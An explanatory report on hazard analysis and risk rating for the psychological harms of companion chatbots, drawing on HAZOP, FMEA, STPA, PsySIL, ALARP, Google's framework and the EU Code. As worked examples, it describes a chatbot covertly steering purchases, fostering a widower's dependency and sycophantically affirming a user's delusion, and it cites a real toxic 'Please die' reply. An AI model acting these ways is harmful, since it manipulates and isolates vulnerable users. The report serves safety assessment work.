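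One of Ari's functions was meant to relieve loneliness. The robot watches the user's face and activity, and offers to set up a video call with a relative if the user seems lonely. The group identified seven hazards in this function from the word "more" alone. Most participants thought they could have found four of them without the method, including loss of privacy. The other three were less obvious. A user might take the robot's interruptions as signs of concern and come to prefer it to people, a hazard the group recorded as "robot addiction" and which is very close to H2. Someone whose expressions kept prompting offers of help might start to see their own face as a problem. A user might also come to doubt their own feelings because the robot kept suggesting they were lonely, which is the erosion of confidence.

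All five participants liked the method, but they were also its authors. *X-HAZOP*, by Menon, Rainer and colleagues, reports a second workshop with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 at a school in Hatfield. This workshop used a smaller robot called Pepper and an eighth guide word, "different". It also revealed another hazard missing from the standard, "cultural flattening", in which a user loses touch with their own culture because the robot's prompts reflect another. Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method.

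Loss of privacy was among the hazards the pupils thought they would have missed, although most of the researchers had considered it easy to find. That suggests the structure helps newcomers most. But neither workshop had a comparison group that discussed the same robot without guide words, so nobody knows how many of these hazards people would have found in an ordinary conversation.

For H2, the natural function to examine is the chatbot's memory. The widower who talks to it every night might meet these deviations:

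- **More:** The chatbot remembers more than he expects. On his wedding anniversary it mentions the hotel where he and his wife spent their honeymoon, which he described once in the spring. He is touched, and his friends, who forgot the date, seem careless by comparison.
- **Less:** After an update, the chatbot no longer knows his wife's name. He feels that he has lost someone again, and spends several evenings telling it everything from the beginning.
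- **Opposite:** He told the chatbot about his sister so that it would encourage him to ring her. What it saved was his complaint about a quarrel they had in March, so whenever he mentions her it sympathises with him about the quarrel, and he puts off the call.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of user-reported risks, provides some evidence for the second deviation. It describes people who became distressed when an update changed a chatbot's familiar personality. One of them called the chatbot a "friend" and the update a "lobotomy".

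The team could reduce the first deviation by making the chatbot forget more, but that would cause the second for users who already depend on it. Participants in Menon and colleagues' study noticed many such links between hazards and wanted the analysis to record them. This link affects the design, since a limit on memory is much safer for new users than for existing ones.

The usual guide words are poorly suited to faults peculiar to machine learning. Chambers (2025), a scientist at the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes adding "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" in the slides *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*. A sample worksheet also uses "bias amplification" and "generalisation failure". The example is a driverless factory vehicle that might misinterpret a shiny floor as open space. The slides carry a disclaimer that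 they don't necessarily reflect HSE policy.

"Overconfidence" describes H3 almost exactly, and "drift" draws attention to gradual change, which the older words tend to miss. In H2, the user may drift while the chatbot stays the same, so the team should apply "drift" to both. The new words should help a team check for known problems, but they are less likely to lead it to unfamiliar ones, because a word like "overconfidence" already names the fault that "more" would leave the team to discover.

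### Failure modes and bow-ties

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of the system's functions. For each one, the team asks how it could fail, what the effect would be, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. The team then scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. In Chambers's factory example, a vision system that misreads its surroundings and fails to detect a person scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An attacker who feeds false signals to the sensors could do slightly worse damage, but that failure scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 because it is much less likely.

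FMEA works well for the parts of the chatbot with a definite job. For example, the chatbot's memory should retrieve the relevant note, and one way it can fail is by retrieving a suspicion without the words "the user thinks". But FMEA is designed to find failures, and a warm reply to a lonely man isn't a failure, so a team that used only this method would probably find the faulty memory behind H3 and miss most of H2.

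A bow-tie diagram puts a single unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls that might prevent the event go between it and its causes, and controls that might limit the damage go between it and its consequences. Fearnley and colleagues draw one for toxic output from a chatbot. They mention a real case in which a user asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about American households led by grandparents, and received a string of insults that ended with "Please die."

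In their diagram, one cause is that developers don't monitor the system enough, and one preventive control is more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The consequences are major and minor psychological harms. Limiting how much a person can use the system is one way to reduce them. More detailed versions add "escalation factors", conditions that could make a control fail.

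A use limit may spare someone a second toxic reply, but it does nothing about the harm from the first. It could also harm a dependent user by suddenly cutting off his main source of company. Chambers also warns that safeguards built on AI may not fail independently, which would weaken layered controls. If a developer uses a second model to catch replies that affirm delusions, but trained it on similar data to the first, it may miss the same replies that the first got wrong.

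Bow-ties are more useful for organising hazards than for finding them, because someone has to choose the central event before drawing one. Toxic output is a good choice because it happens at a particular moment. H2 has no obvious central event. The team could use the first time the widower cancels a visit to stay in and talk to the chatbot, but much of the harm may already have happened by then.

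### Trying the methods on machine learning systems

Rismani and colleagues ran the most complete test of STPA, applying it to three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. All four steps worked on all three systems with changes, which the researchers turned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

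Two of the changes are directly relevant to psychological harm. The list of losses now includes a patient's comfort and autonomy and an artist's creativity, as well as loss of life and injury. The analysis also identified scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system does faster than anyone adapts the safeguards. Traditional STPA was designed for systems with fixed capabilities and doesn't usually consider such scenarios. The example chatbot would have this problem whenever its developer extended its memory.

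The sepsis model shows why it helps to analyse the whole system. The model might be acceptably accurate when tested alone, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alert or trusted it too much. Rismani and colleagues note that people without specialist training often misunderstand what the AI they use can do. Likewise, testing the chatbot's replies one at a time would not reveal that a user treats them as independent confirmation.

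The study shows the method is workable, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods would. One researcher carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards with experts and against published work. Nobody analysed the same systems by another method or waited to see which hazards led to real harm.

Practitioners who manage AI risks have mixed opinions of FMEA and STPA. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 of them at six companies in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Participants heard a five-minute introduction to each method and discussed each for about ten minutes. They welcomed the structure because their own practice was often improvised. Many liked that STPA starts with people and what they could lose, and they noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to consider how people interact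 with a system.

Their doubts were mostly about general-purpose models and company incentives. Several asked how anyone could analyse a language model that has no defined use, or has a great many. They also expected resistance from product teams, whose employers reward them for launching products. These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of whether the methods work. Rismani and colleagues conclude that such methods are necessary but not sufficient, partly because no one can use them to decide whether a technology should exist.

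PHASE partly answers the worry about general-purpose models. For the image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague to analyse, so the researchers narrowed the boundary to making and publishing a particular storyboard. The chatbot's team could do the same by analysing a user who returns to one suspicion over several sessions, or one who talks to the chatbot every night. The team would then need to explain why it chose those uses and left out others.

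The amount of work is another obstacle. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. The four categories can yield up to 80 unsafe control actions, which can yield 320 loss scenarios.

Language models can do much of this writing. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used one to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 groups of people, from hikers to local businesses, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would otherwise have missed some of them, such as sending people to ecologically sensitive areas.

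However, a long list of hazards may include irrelevant ones. One of the 50 hazards was that the system doesn't personalise its recommendations well enough, and the suggested remedies included connecting users' social media accounts. That may be reasonable for a trail guide, but closer personalisation can cause H2 in the example chatbot, so a team that accepted the suggestion would increase that hazard.

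The tool that helps with the analysis can also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the results, or a report released with unresolved errors. If the chatbot's team asks the model behind the chatbot to list the chatbot's hazards, any tendency the model has to agree with people could affect the list as well.

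### Hazards that nobody in the room thinks of

All these methods depend on what the people using them can imagine. A guide word prompts a question, but someone still has to think of the answer, and an STPA diagram contains only what the analysts put in it. One of the practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed worried about "unknown unknowns", and others worried about who took part in the analysis, since a team of similar people is likely to have similar blind spots. More effort can't fully solve this. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) accepts that nobody can list every possible harm from AI systems, because there are too many ways for harm to happen.

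Hong and colleagues respond that calling a consequence "unintended" shows only that nobody anticipated it, not that nobody could have. That seems right for much of H2 and H3, where the person who could have predicted the harm often wasn't at the meeting. A psychiatric nurse, for example, would hardly be surprised that constant agreement can strengthen a delusion.

Clinicians and users should therefore take part in the analysis, not just comment on the finished list. Fearnley and colleagues call for collaboration with mental health professionals, and point out that bringing in outside specialists worked when safety assessments began to cover environmental damage. For example, engineers may assume that flatly contradicting a delusion is the safe reply, but a clinician could warn that this may drive the user away from anyone who doubts him. Blunt contradiction would then be added to the H3 table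 as an unsafe control action.

Users know other things, such as which features they find hard to leave alone and what they do when the chatbot refuses a request. Menon and colleagues' workshops provide modest evidence that different groups notice different hazards. The pupils realised sooner than the researchers that some cultures value stillness and silence, which the robot's prompts to exercise or socialise would disturb. The researchers attributed this partly to the pupils' different backgrounds.

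Recruiting the right users is hard. People in the middle of a delusion may be unable to take part safely, and those who depend on the chatbot may defend it. People who have recovered or cut down, and relatives who watched it happen, are probably the best sources. Participants will also need a clear description of the system. Menon and colleagues developed a companion method that uses guide words to help people improve written accounts of a robot, including stories, so that participants without technical training can follow them. They tested it on writers revising their own fiction, but haven't yet run the two methods together from start to finish.

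Written accounts can include people who would never attend a workshop. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. The most common theme was difficulty regulating one's own use. That supports including H2, but the posts can't show how common the problem is among users in general, because people joined these communities to discuss it. The posts are an even weaker source for H3, since someone who believes the chatbot is right about the neighbours has no reason to post a complaint.

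Reported cases of severe harm can fill some of that gap. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used their 18 cases to design simulated conversations, then sorted the harmful replies into 15 failure patterns that a team could compare with its own list of hazards. But such reports come only after the harm has happened. The researchers note that Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, added suicide prevention features only after a lawsuit.

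A developer can also test how well its analysts spot problems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for the people who decide whether a system is safe. In one, they have 90 minutes to go through the system with guide words, without automated help, and find objections that nobody has recorded. In another, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. The chatbot's team could adapt this by removing a known hazard, such as grief after an update, from the workshop briefing and seeing whether the participants rediscover it. This tests only for known hazards, but a group that misses those is unlikely to do better at finding unknown ones.

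Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists of hazards. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing, using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and a second finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four remain.

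The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. Two groups of engineers from the same office might overlook the same ten hazards and produce nearly identical lists, and the estimate would then wrongly suggest that almost nothing was missing. Using one team of engineers and one of clinicians and former users would give a more believable figure. Even then, the developer shouldn't claim in the safety case to have found every hazard. The developer can state who looked, by what methods and at which version of the chatbot, and commit to looking again whenever the memory changes or a complaint matches nothing on the list.

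## Rating the risks and setting a limit

After listing the hazards, a team has to decide where to put its effort and when to stop. Engineers make these decisions separately. They rate each hazard before adding any controls, and the rating determines how rigorous the work on it has to be. Later they compare the remaining risk with an accepted limit. The initial rating, whether high or low, therefore doesn't determine whether the product is acceptably safe.

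### How car engineers rate a hazard

IEC 61508 sets a safety function's level by how much risk the function has to remove. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, uses a simpler method. Engineers imagine a fault in a particular driving situation and choose a class for its severity, exposure and controllability:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
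- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time is E4, 1% to 10% is E3, and less than 1% is E2.
- Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

A table converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If the steering suddenly turns by itself at motorway speed, people may die (S3), driving at that speed is common (E4) and few drivers could recover (C3), so the steering needs level D. The same fault at walking pace in a car park might rate S1, E3 and C1, which gives no level, so ordinary quality control is enough.

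The rating leaves out how often the fault occurs because the level determines how rare the fault has to become. For level D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The standard also recommends stricter design and testing methods as the level rises.

### PsySIL and its arithmetic

Sirgabsou and colleagues adapted this scheme for the state of mind of people in self-driving cars and named the result the Psychological Safety Integrity Level (PsySIL). It has the same four levels. The main change is to severity, which they rate on an existing scale that sorts psychological effects by how long they last.

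| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal: short-term effects, such as a raised heart rate | Very low | Simple |
| 2 | Moderate: medium-term effects, such as psychological strain | Low | Normal |
| 3 | Critical: long-term effects, such as depression or anxiety | Medium | Difficult or impossible |
| 4 | (none) | High | (none) |

The levels are set out in a grid of 36 combinations of severity, exposure and controllability classes. The sum of the three class numbers determines the level: 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and 6 or less gives no level. Half of the combinations get a level, and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, gets D. The ASIL table follows the same rule.

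In their example, a driver's car swerves during a lane change. They rate the driver's stress as moderate (S2) because it is unlikely to lead to depression or anxiety. Lane changes are common (E4), and they call the situation simply controllable (C1) because the driver or the car has several manoeuvres available. The total is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, which gives level A, the same level they report.

The C1 rating is hard to reconcile with a car that won't hand over control and gives a vague warning. C3 seems more accurate from the driver's perspective, and it would raise the total to 9 and the level from A to C.

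Adding class numbers makes sense if each step up multiplies the risk by about the same amount, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. In ISO 26262, each step in exposure or controllability is roughly tenfold, so a tenfold fall in the share of drivers who fail to avoid the harm can fairly offset a situation being ten times as common. PsySIL gives no numerical ranges for its classes, so nobody can check whether its steps are equal. When its class numbers are added, a racing heart in a common situation (S1, E4, C3) gets the same total as lasting depression in an uncommon one (S3, E2, C3).

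Sirgabsou and colleagues also don't specify what each level requires, except that higher levels need stricter enforcement of the safety goals. A chatbot team would have to set the requirements itself. For example, it might require automated tests of the chatbot's replies at level A and a study of real users at level C.

### Rating the chatbot's hazards

A hazard has no rating until someone specifies the situation. For the example chatbot, the team might choose these:

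| Hazard and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: a user asks for help with a purchase, and the chatbot covertly steers the choice | S1 | E4 | C3 | 8 | B |
| H2: an isolated user talks to the chatbot every night, and it encourages this | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | C |
| H3: a user keeps returning to a private suspicion, and the chatbot affirms it | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | B |

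Exposure is high for H1 because people constantly ask about purchases, and they can't resist an influence they don't notice. Severity is low because the usual result is annoyance, but the scale has no class for wasted money or for the process harm of being manipulated. If the team instead rated advice about stopping a medicine, severity might rise to S3 and exposure might fall to E2, but the level would still be B.

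Isolation under H2 can last for years and contribute to depression, which makes it S3. Loneliness is common, though most users don't spend every evening with a chatbot, so E3 seems reasonable. H3 can also have lasting effects, but fewer users bring such suspicions to the chatbot.

The controllability rating depends on how long the person has been using the system. In the first week, the widower can still easily ring his sister instead, and the man who suspects his neighbours may still take a friend's doubts seriously. C2 would be fair for both, which would lower H2 to B and H3 to A. After six months of nightly use or repeated agreement, C3 is more realistic. The scope statement covers the first 12 months of use, so the team should keep the higher ratings that apply at six months.

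H1 and H3 both get level B, although one usually costs a user a little money and the other can put someone in hospital. The team can't tell from the level alone which to fix first, so it should keep the three classes next to the level.

Exposure is also ambiguous, because it can refer to all users or to the one at risk. H3 is rated E2 because few of the 10 million users want to discuss coded signals. But the man with the suspicion may raise it every day. For him the exposure is E4, the total is 10 and the level is D. Car engineers seldom face such a large gap, because most drivers change lanes about equally often. With a chatbot, dangerous situations can be concentrated in a small group of users, and averaging over all users can obscure that group.

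### A rare harm among 10 million users

A severe harm that nobody can control but that seldom has a chance to occur rates S3, E1 and C3. The total is 7, so the harm gets only level A, the same level as in the frightened driver example.

Suppose that each week one user in 100,000 is in an acute crisis and asks the chatbot whether their family has been replaced by impostors, and that the chatbot plays along one time in 20. With 10 million users, 100 people ask each week and five get a dangerous answer, or 260 people a year. A small rival with 10,000 users and the same failure rate would give one such answer about every four years, but both products get level A.

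There is an argument for giving a widely used product the same rating as one with few users, because each user runs the same risk with either. Under ISO 26262, engineers likewise ignore how many vehicles carry a part when they rate exposure. But the higher ratings in that standard also come with a strict target for the failure rate, which keeps down the total harm across all vehicles. PsySIL has no such target, so nothing in it limits the total harm across all users.

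The simplest remedy is to record each hazard's level alongside an estimate of how many people the hazard will harm in a year. The estimate will be rough, but even a range of 50 to 1,000 would show that level A is too low for the impostor example. The team can then raise the level by hand and record why.

### Testing the assumptions

Rating severity by duration works tolerably well for stress in a car, which usually fades, but badly for a crisis. A suicidal impulse may last less than an hour and would then be rated marginal, even though the person may die. The severity classes don't mention death. A mild unease that lasts for years, meanwhile, could be rated critical. A chatbot team could consider duration alongside other factors, such as whether the person can still work, needs hospital care or is in danger of dying.

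The scale also depends on symptoms. The widower who looks forward to his nightly conversation has no raised heart rate, strain or depression, so on a strict reading H2 has no severity until he becomes ill. The S3 in the table is based on where his isolation may lead. Another rater could reasonably consider only his current condition and give H2 an S1, which would lower the level from C to A.

Assuming an average mental state is more of a problem, since people outside the average are most at risk under H2 and H3. Sirgabsou and colleagues make this assumption because they think it may be impossible to ensure safety for people of all backgrounds, and the limit is reasonable for a first proposal.

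One repair is to treat vulnerability as a separate factor. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, quote a formula from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum runs over every hazardous event h, and P(h) is the event's probability. Suppose 99% of the chatbot's users have a vulnerability of 1 and the other 1% have a vulnerability of 50. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49, so the total risk is only about 50% higher than if everyone had a vulnerability of 1. But the more vulnerable 1%, which is 100,000 people, bear about a third of all the harm. A team would miss this if it rated only the average user, and would underestimate it if it used only the total. Rating vulnerable groups separately is better than adding a factor to an average.

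Flehmig and colleagues consider even this formula too narrow, because it leaves out how well the technology, its operators and their organisation work together. They propose a multiplier for this, from just above 0 to 2. In their case study, an AI system warns operators of hydrogen leaks while a ship refuels. Standard calculations suggest that adding a monitor for the AI reduces risk, but they point out that a poorly explained one could confuse the operators and increase it. A chatbot could also increase risk by showing so many warnings that users stop reading them. They haven't validated the multiplier, and it suits a control room better than a person alone at home, who has no training, procedures or colleagues to assess.

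Controllability is the weakest part of PsySIL for a chatbot. H3 impairs the judgement a user needs to resist it, so severity and controllability get worse together, but adding separate scores for them treats them as unrelated.

The definition of controllability in PsySIL creates a second problem, because it includes the system's own ability to avoid causing harm, for instance by explaining itself in good time. A developer could argue that H2 should be rated "simply controllable" because the chatbot reminds lonely users to call a friend. The total would then fall from 9 to 7 and the level from C to A, so the developer would put less work into checking whether the reminder has any effect. ISO 26262 avoids this circularity by having engineers rate the hazard as if the built-in safety mechanisms were absent, and a chatbot team should do the same.

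A team can measure some of this. For H1, it could show volunteers a covertly steered recommendation and count how many notice the steering and correct for it. If fewer than 90% do, H1 would be rated C3 under the car standard's threshold. Nobody could ethically run the same experiment for H3 on people prone to delusions, so H3's rating will depend on clinicians' judgement.

Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe their analysis as a high-level estimate that "falls far short" of showing how a person's experience can heighten the risk, and they say that extending the work from self-driving cars to other autonomous systems needs more research. PsySIL is therefore useful to a chatbot team mainly as a structured way to argue about hazards, and its letter ratings shouldn't be presented as measurements in a safety case.

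### Deciding how much risk to accept

In Britain, the usual rule is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine, established what "reasonably practicable" means. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than it seems worth is still required.

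In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies ALARP between two limits. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures concern hazards such as chemical plants, where thousands of people live nearby. Applied to 10 million chatbot users, the upper limit would permit 1,000 deaths a year and the lower limit 10. The public would not accept either number if it were reported, and no similar limits exist for delusion or dependency.

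ALARP works best for cheap, targeted fixes. Suppose a memory that records who said what costs £300,000 a year and prevents 60 serious cases of H3, or £5,000 a case. The developer could hardly call that cost grossly disproportionate. Switching off memory for everyone might prevent 80 cases, but millions of people would lose a feature they value, and some who already depend on the chatbot would be distressed. ALARP gives no clear answer here, because someone first has to decide how many people's small inconvenience outweighs one person's breakdown.

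The developer also should not count revenue that comes from the harm as a cost of preventing it. If H1 keeps people paying for subscriptions they meant to cancel, removing it will reduce revenue. A developer that counted this loss as a cost of the precaution would be using its gains from manipulation to justify more manipulation.

Another approach compares the product with what people would otherwise use. French railways have long applied a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. This avoids putting a price on harm, and it works well when one railway line replaces another. But it is often unclear what people would use instead of a chatbot. The widower might otherwise ring his sister, watch television or talk to a rival chatbot with fewer safeguards. The example chatbot could look harmful, harmless or helpful depending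 on which of these it is compared with.

The word "overall" also allows gains for some people to offset losses for others. If, of 1,000 lonely users, the chatbot leaves 200 less isolated than they would otherwise have been and 100 more isolated, it passes the comparison despite the harm to those 100. The standard can also fall over time. If every chatbot on the market flatters its users, a new one passes even if it flatters them just as much.

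Medical regulators more often weigh benefit against risk. Under ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, a manufacturer that can't reduce a risk to its usual limit may still argue that the device's medical benefit outweighs that risk. A heart valve that sometimes causes a stroke can be acceptable because the patient might die without it. The same patient takes the risk and gets the benefit, and normally agrees to the operation after a doctor has explained both.

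The people who benefit from a chatbot are usually not the people it harms. A student gets help with an essay, while another user becomes more convinced that his neighbours are signalling to him. If the developer weighs total benefits against total harms, enough time saved on homework will outweigh almost any number of delusions, provided that they are rare among users. The test is more demanding if the developer applies it to each group separately. The developer would then have to show, without counting the benefits to students, that people prone to such suspicions gain more from the chatbot than they lose, and that isolated people do too.

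A sensible first step is to set a ceiling on the risk to the most vulnerable group, which no benefit to other people can override. Below the ceiling, the team then applies ALARP to each precaution and weighs the remaining risk against the benefits to the same group. Comparison with other products works best as a check, since doing worse than a rival strongly suggests that a precaution the team left out was practicable.

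### Google's rule for accepting risk

A few AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Gemini and the company's other most capable models, is among the most relevant here because it includes manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the manipulation threshold in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The current version of the framework is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which was still the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in late July.

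The framework depends on Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

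The decision to release a model then goes through several steps:

1. **Test the model's abilities.** Evaluators look for signs that it is approaching a threshold. They set an alert slightly below the threshold, so that a model doesn't pass it unnoticed before the next full assessment.
2. **Accept or continue.** If the model hasn't reached any threshold, Google treats its risk as acceptable for the purposes of the framework.
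3. **Add safeguards and write a safety case.** If the model has reached a critical threshold, staff develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and support that assessment with a safety case.
4. **Review.** A governance body inside the company has to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. Staff may revise the case later if incidents or monitoring reveal something new.

The framework sets no numerical limit on how much remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and what other public models can do. If rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk. The argument is correct about one release, but every company can use it at once, which is a weakness of any comparison with the market.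 Google acknowledges part of this problem when it says that some safeguards will benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. It also concedes that its assessments will often involve subjective judgement, and it aims to balance safety with innovation.

The example chatbot's hazards mostly fall outside these rules. Google defines the manipulation risk as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model to cause large-scale harm. A fraudster who used a chatbot to talk thousands of pensioners out of their savings might qualify. But nobody is misusing the chatbot when a widower grows dependent on it, or when it agrees with a user about the neighbours. Even H1 would probably not count if the chatbot steered users towards the developer's own subscriptions, because the framework deals with outside "threat actors".

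A threshold based on ability is also a poor fit for these hazards. To cause H2 or H3, the chatbot only needs to be warm, have a good memory and tend to agree with users; it doesn't have to be unusually persuasive. An update could make the chatbot much more affectionate without increasing any ability that the evaluators test.

Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Some forms of manipulation would fit naturally in this tier, but so far Google has set such levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might evade human control. It says it may add others. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that manipulation testing is now part of a major release and that outside testers did some of the work. The report's evaluations of safeguards against misuse, however,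 cover only cyberattacks and weapons.

Google may still address dependency, since it says its other responsibility and safety practices deal with risks outside the framework. But the framework doesn't require a safety case for those risks, so a chatbot could leave 100,000 people dependent on it without Google having to produce one.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the chapter requires every signatory to assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

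The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, especially over many turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. This description is closer to H1 than Google's threshold is. It doesn't require an outside wrongdoer, so it could arguably cover a developer that used its own chatbot to steer millions of customers. A single user buying the wrong subscription would still be far too small a harm to count.

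Dependency and private delusions don't fit the description either, because nobody is strategically distorting anyone's beliefs. The Code may still cover them, because signatories also have to look for systemic risks it doesn't name, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health that spread at scale. A developer with evidence that a tenth of its users were becoming isolated would find it hard to explain why that didn't qualify. The argument is much weaker for H3, which may affect only a few hundred people.

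Google's framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical threshold. The Code instead requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers that justifies accepting the remaining systemic risks. Signatories choose their own criteria, so two companies could accept different amounts of the same risk. If the example chatbot's developer builds on another company's model, most of these duties fall on that company, which may know little about how the chatbot uses its memory.

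### Limits for the example chatbot

The developer therefore has to write most of its own limits. An invented set might look like this:

| Hazard | Limit |
|---|---|
| H1 | No known covert steering that benefits the developer, and any other covert steering in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations about a decision |
| H2 | After six months, isolated users see friends and relatives at least 95% as often as similar people who don't use the chatbot |
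| H3 | The chatbot affirms a private suspicion beyond its evidence in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions that raise one, and contributes to no more than 20 severe episodes a year |

The first limit for H1 is absolute because the developer can choose not to profit from manipulation, whereas no test can rule out every misleading reply. The limit for H2 is based on outcomes because harm can occur without any single reply being at fault. The 5% margin allows for measurement error and for small differences that may not matter, and a critic could reasonably ask for a different margin.

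The last figure in the table shows why the ceiling should apply to the vulnerable group. Twenty severe episodes a year among 10 million users is an average risk of 1 in 500,000. But if all 20 occur among 20,000 people who are prone to such suspicions, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the level HSE regards as intolerable for the public, although HSE's figure concerns death and most of these episodes would not be fatal. Applying HSE's ceiling to this group would allow only two episodes a year.

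Choosing between a limit of two episodes a year and a limit of 20 is a value judgement, and the developer has an interest in the answer. It should set the limits with people who have less to gain, including clinicians and former users who came to harm. It should also set them before it sees any test results, since a team that already knows its chatbot contributes to 18 episodes a year is likely to find reasons why 20 is acceptable.

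## Keeping a psychosocial hazard log

By this stage the example chatbot's team has identified three hazards, rated each one and set limits. It has also made judgements that someone will question later, such as how many severe episodes a year to accept. A hazard log records all of this in one place. *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the Ministry of Defence's guidance for British defence projects, says the log should let a reader trace which decisions a team made, when and why. For each hazard, the team either recommends further action or formally accepts the remaining risk and explains why reducing it further isn't reasonably practicable.

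No standard log for the psychological harms of chatbots appears to have been published, although some developers may keep private ones. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) gives designers minimum requirements to check a product against, but a checklist doesn't record what a team decided about each hazard. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, produced hazard logs for two health chatbots, one of them used in NHS hospitals. The hazards for the other, which helps with diabetes in pregnancy, include a wrong dose and a missing dose, but these are failures of medical advice and don't resemble H2. A chatbot team therefore has to borrow from people who keep similar records for robots, hospital software and workplaces.

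### Ethical hazards in two robot toys

BS 8611, first published in 2016, is a British standard on the ethical design of robots. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, reports that the standard's definition of ethical harm covers anything likely to damage people's psychological wellbeing or the wellbeing of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of that harm, and ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. BS 8611 applies severity to the exposure, whereas the ISO/IEC definition of risk applies it to the harm, so a team that followed BS 8611 literally could rank a common annoyance above a rare mental breakdown.

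The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of trust and anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as if it were human). For each hazard, the standard suggests ways to reduce the risk and ways to check that those measures work.

*BS 8611:2023* (2023), BSI's summary of the current edition, describes changes meant to help users identify ethical risks. BSI counts psychological and social hazards as ethical ones and leaves "safety elements" to other standards. If a chatbot developer follows this division and records user dependency under ethics, the people who review the safety case may never see it.

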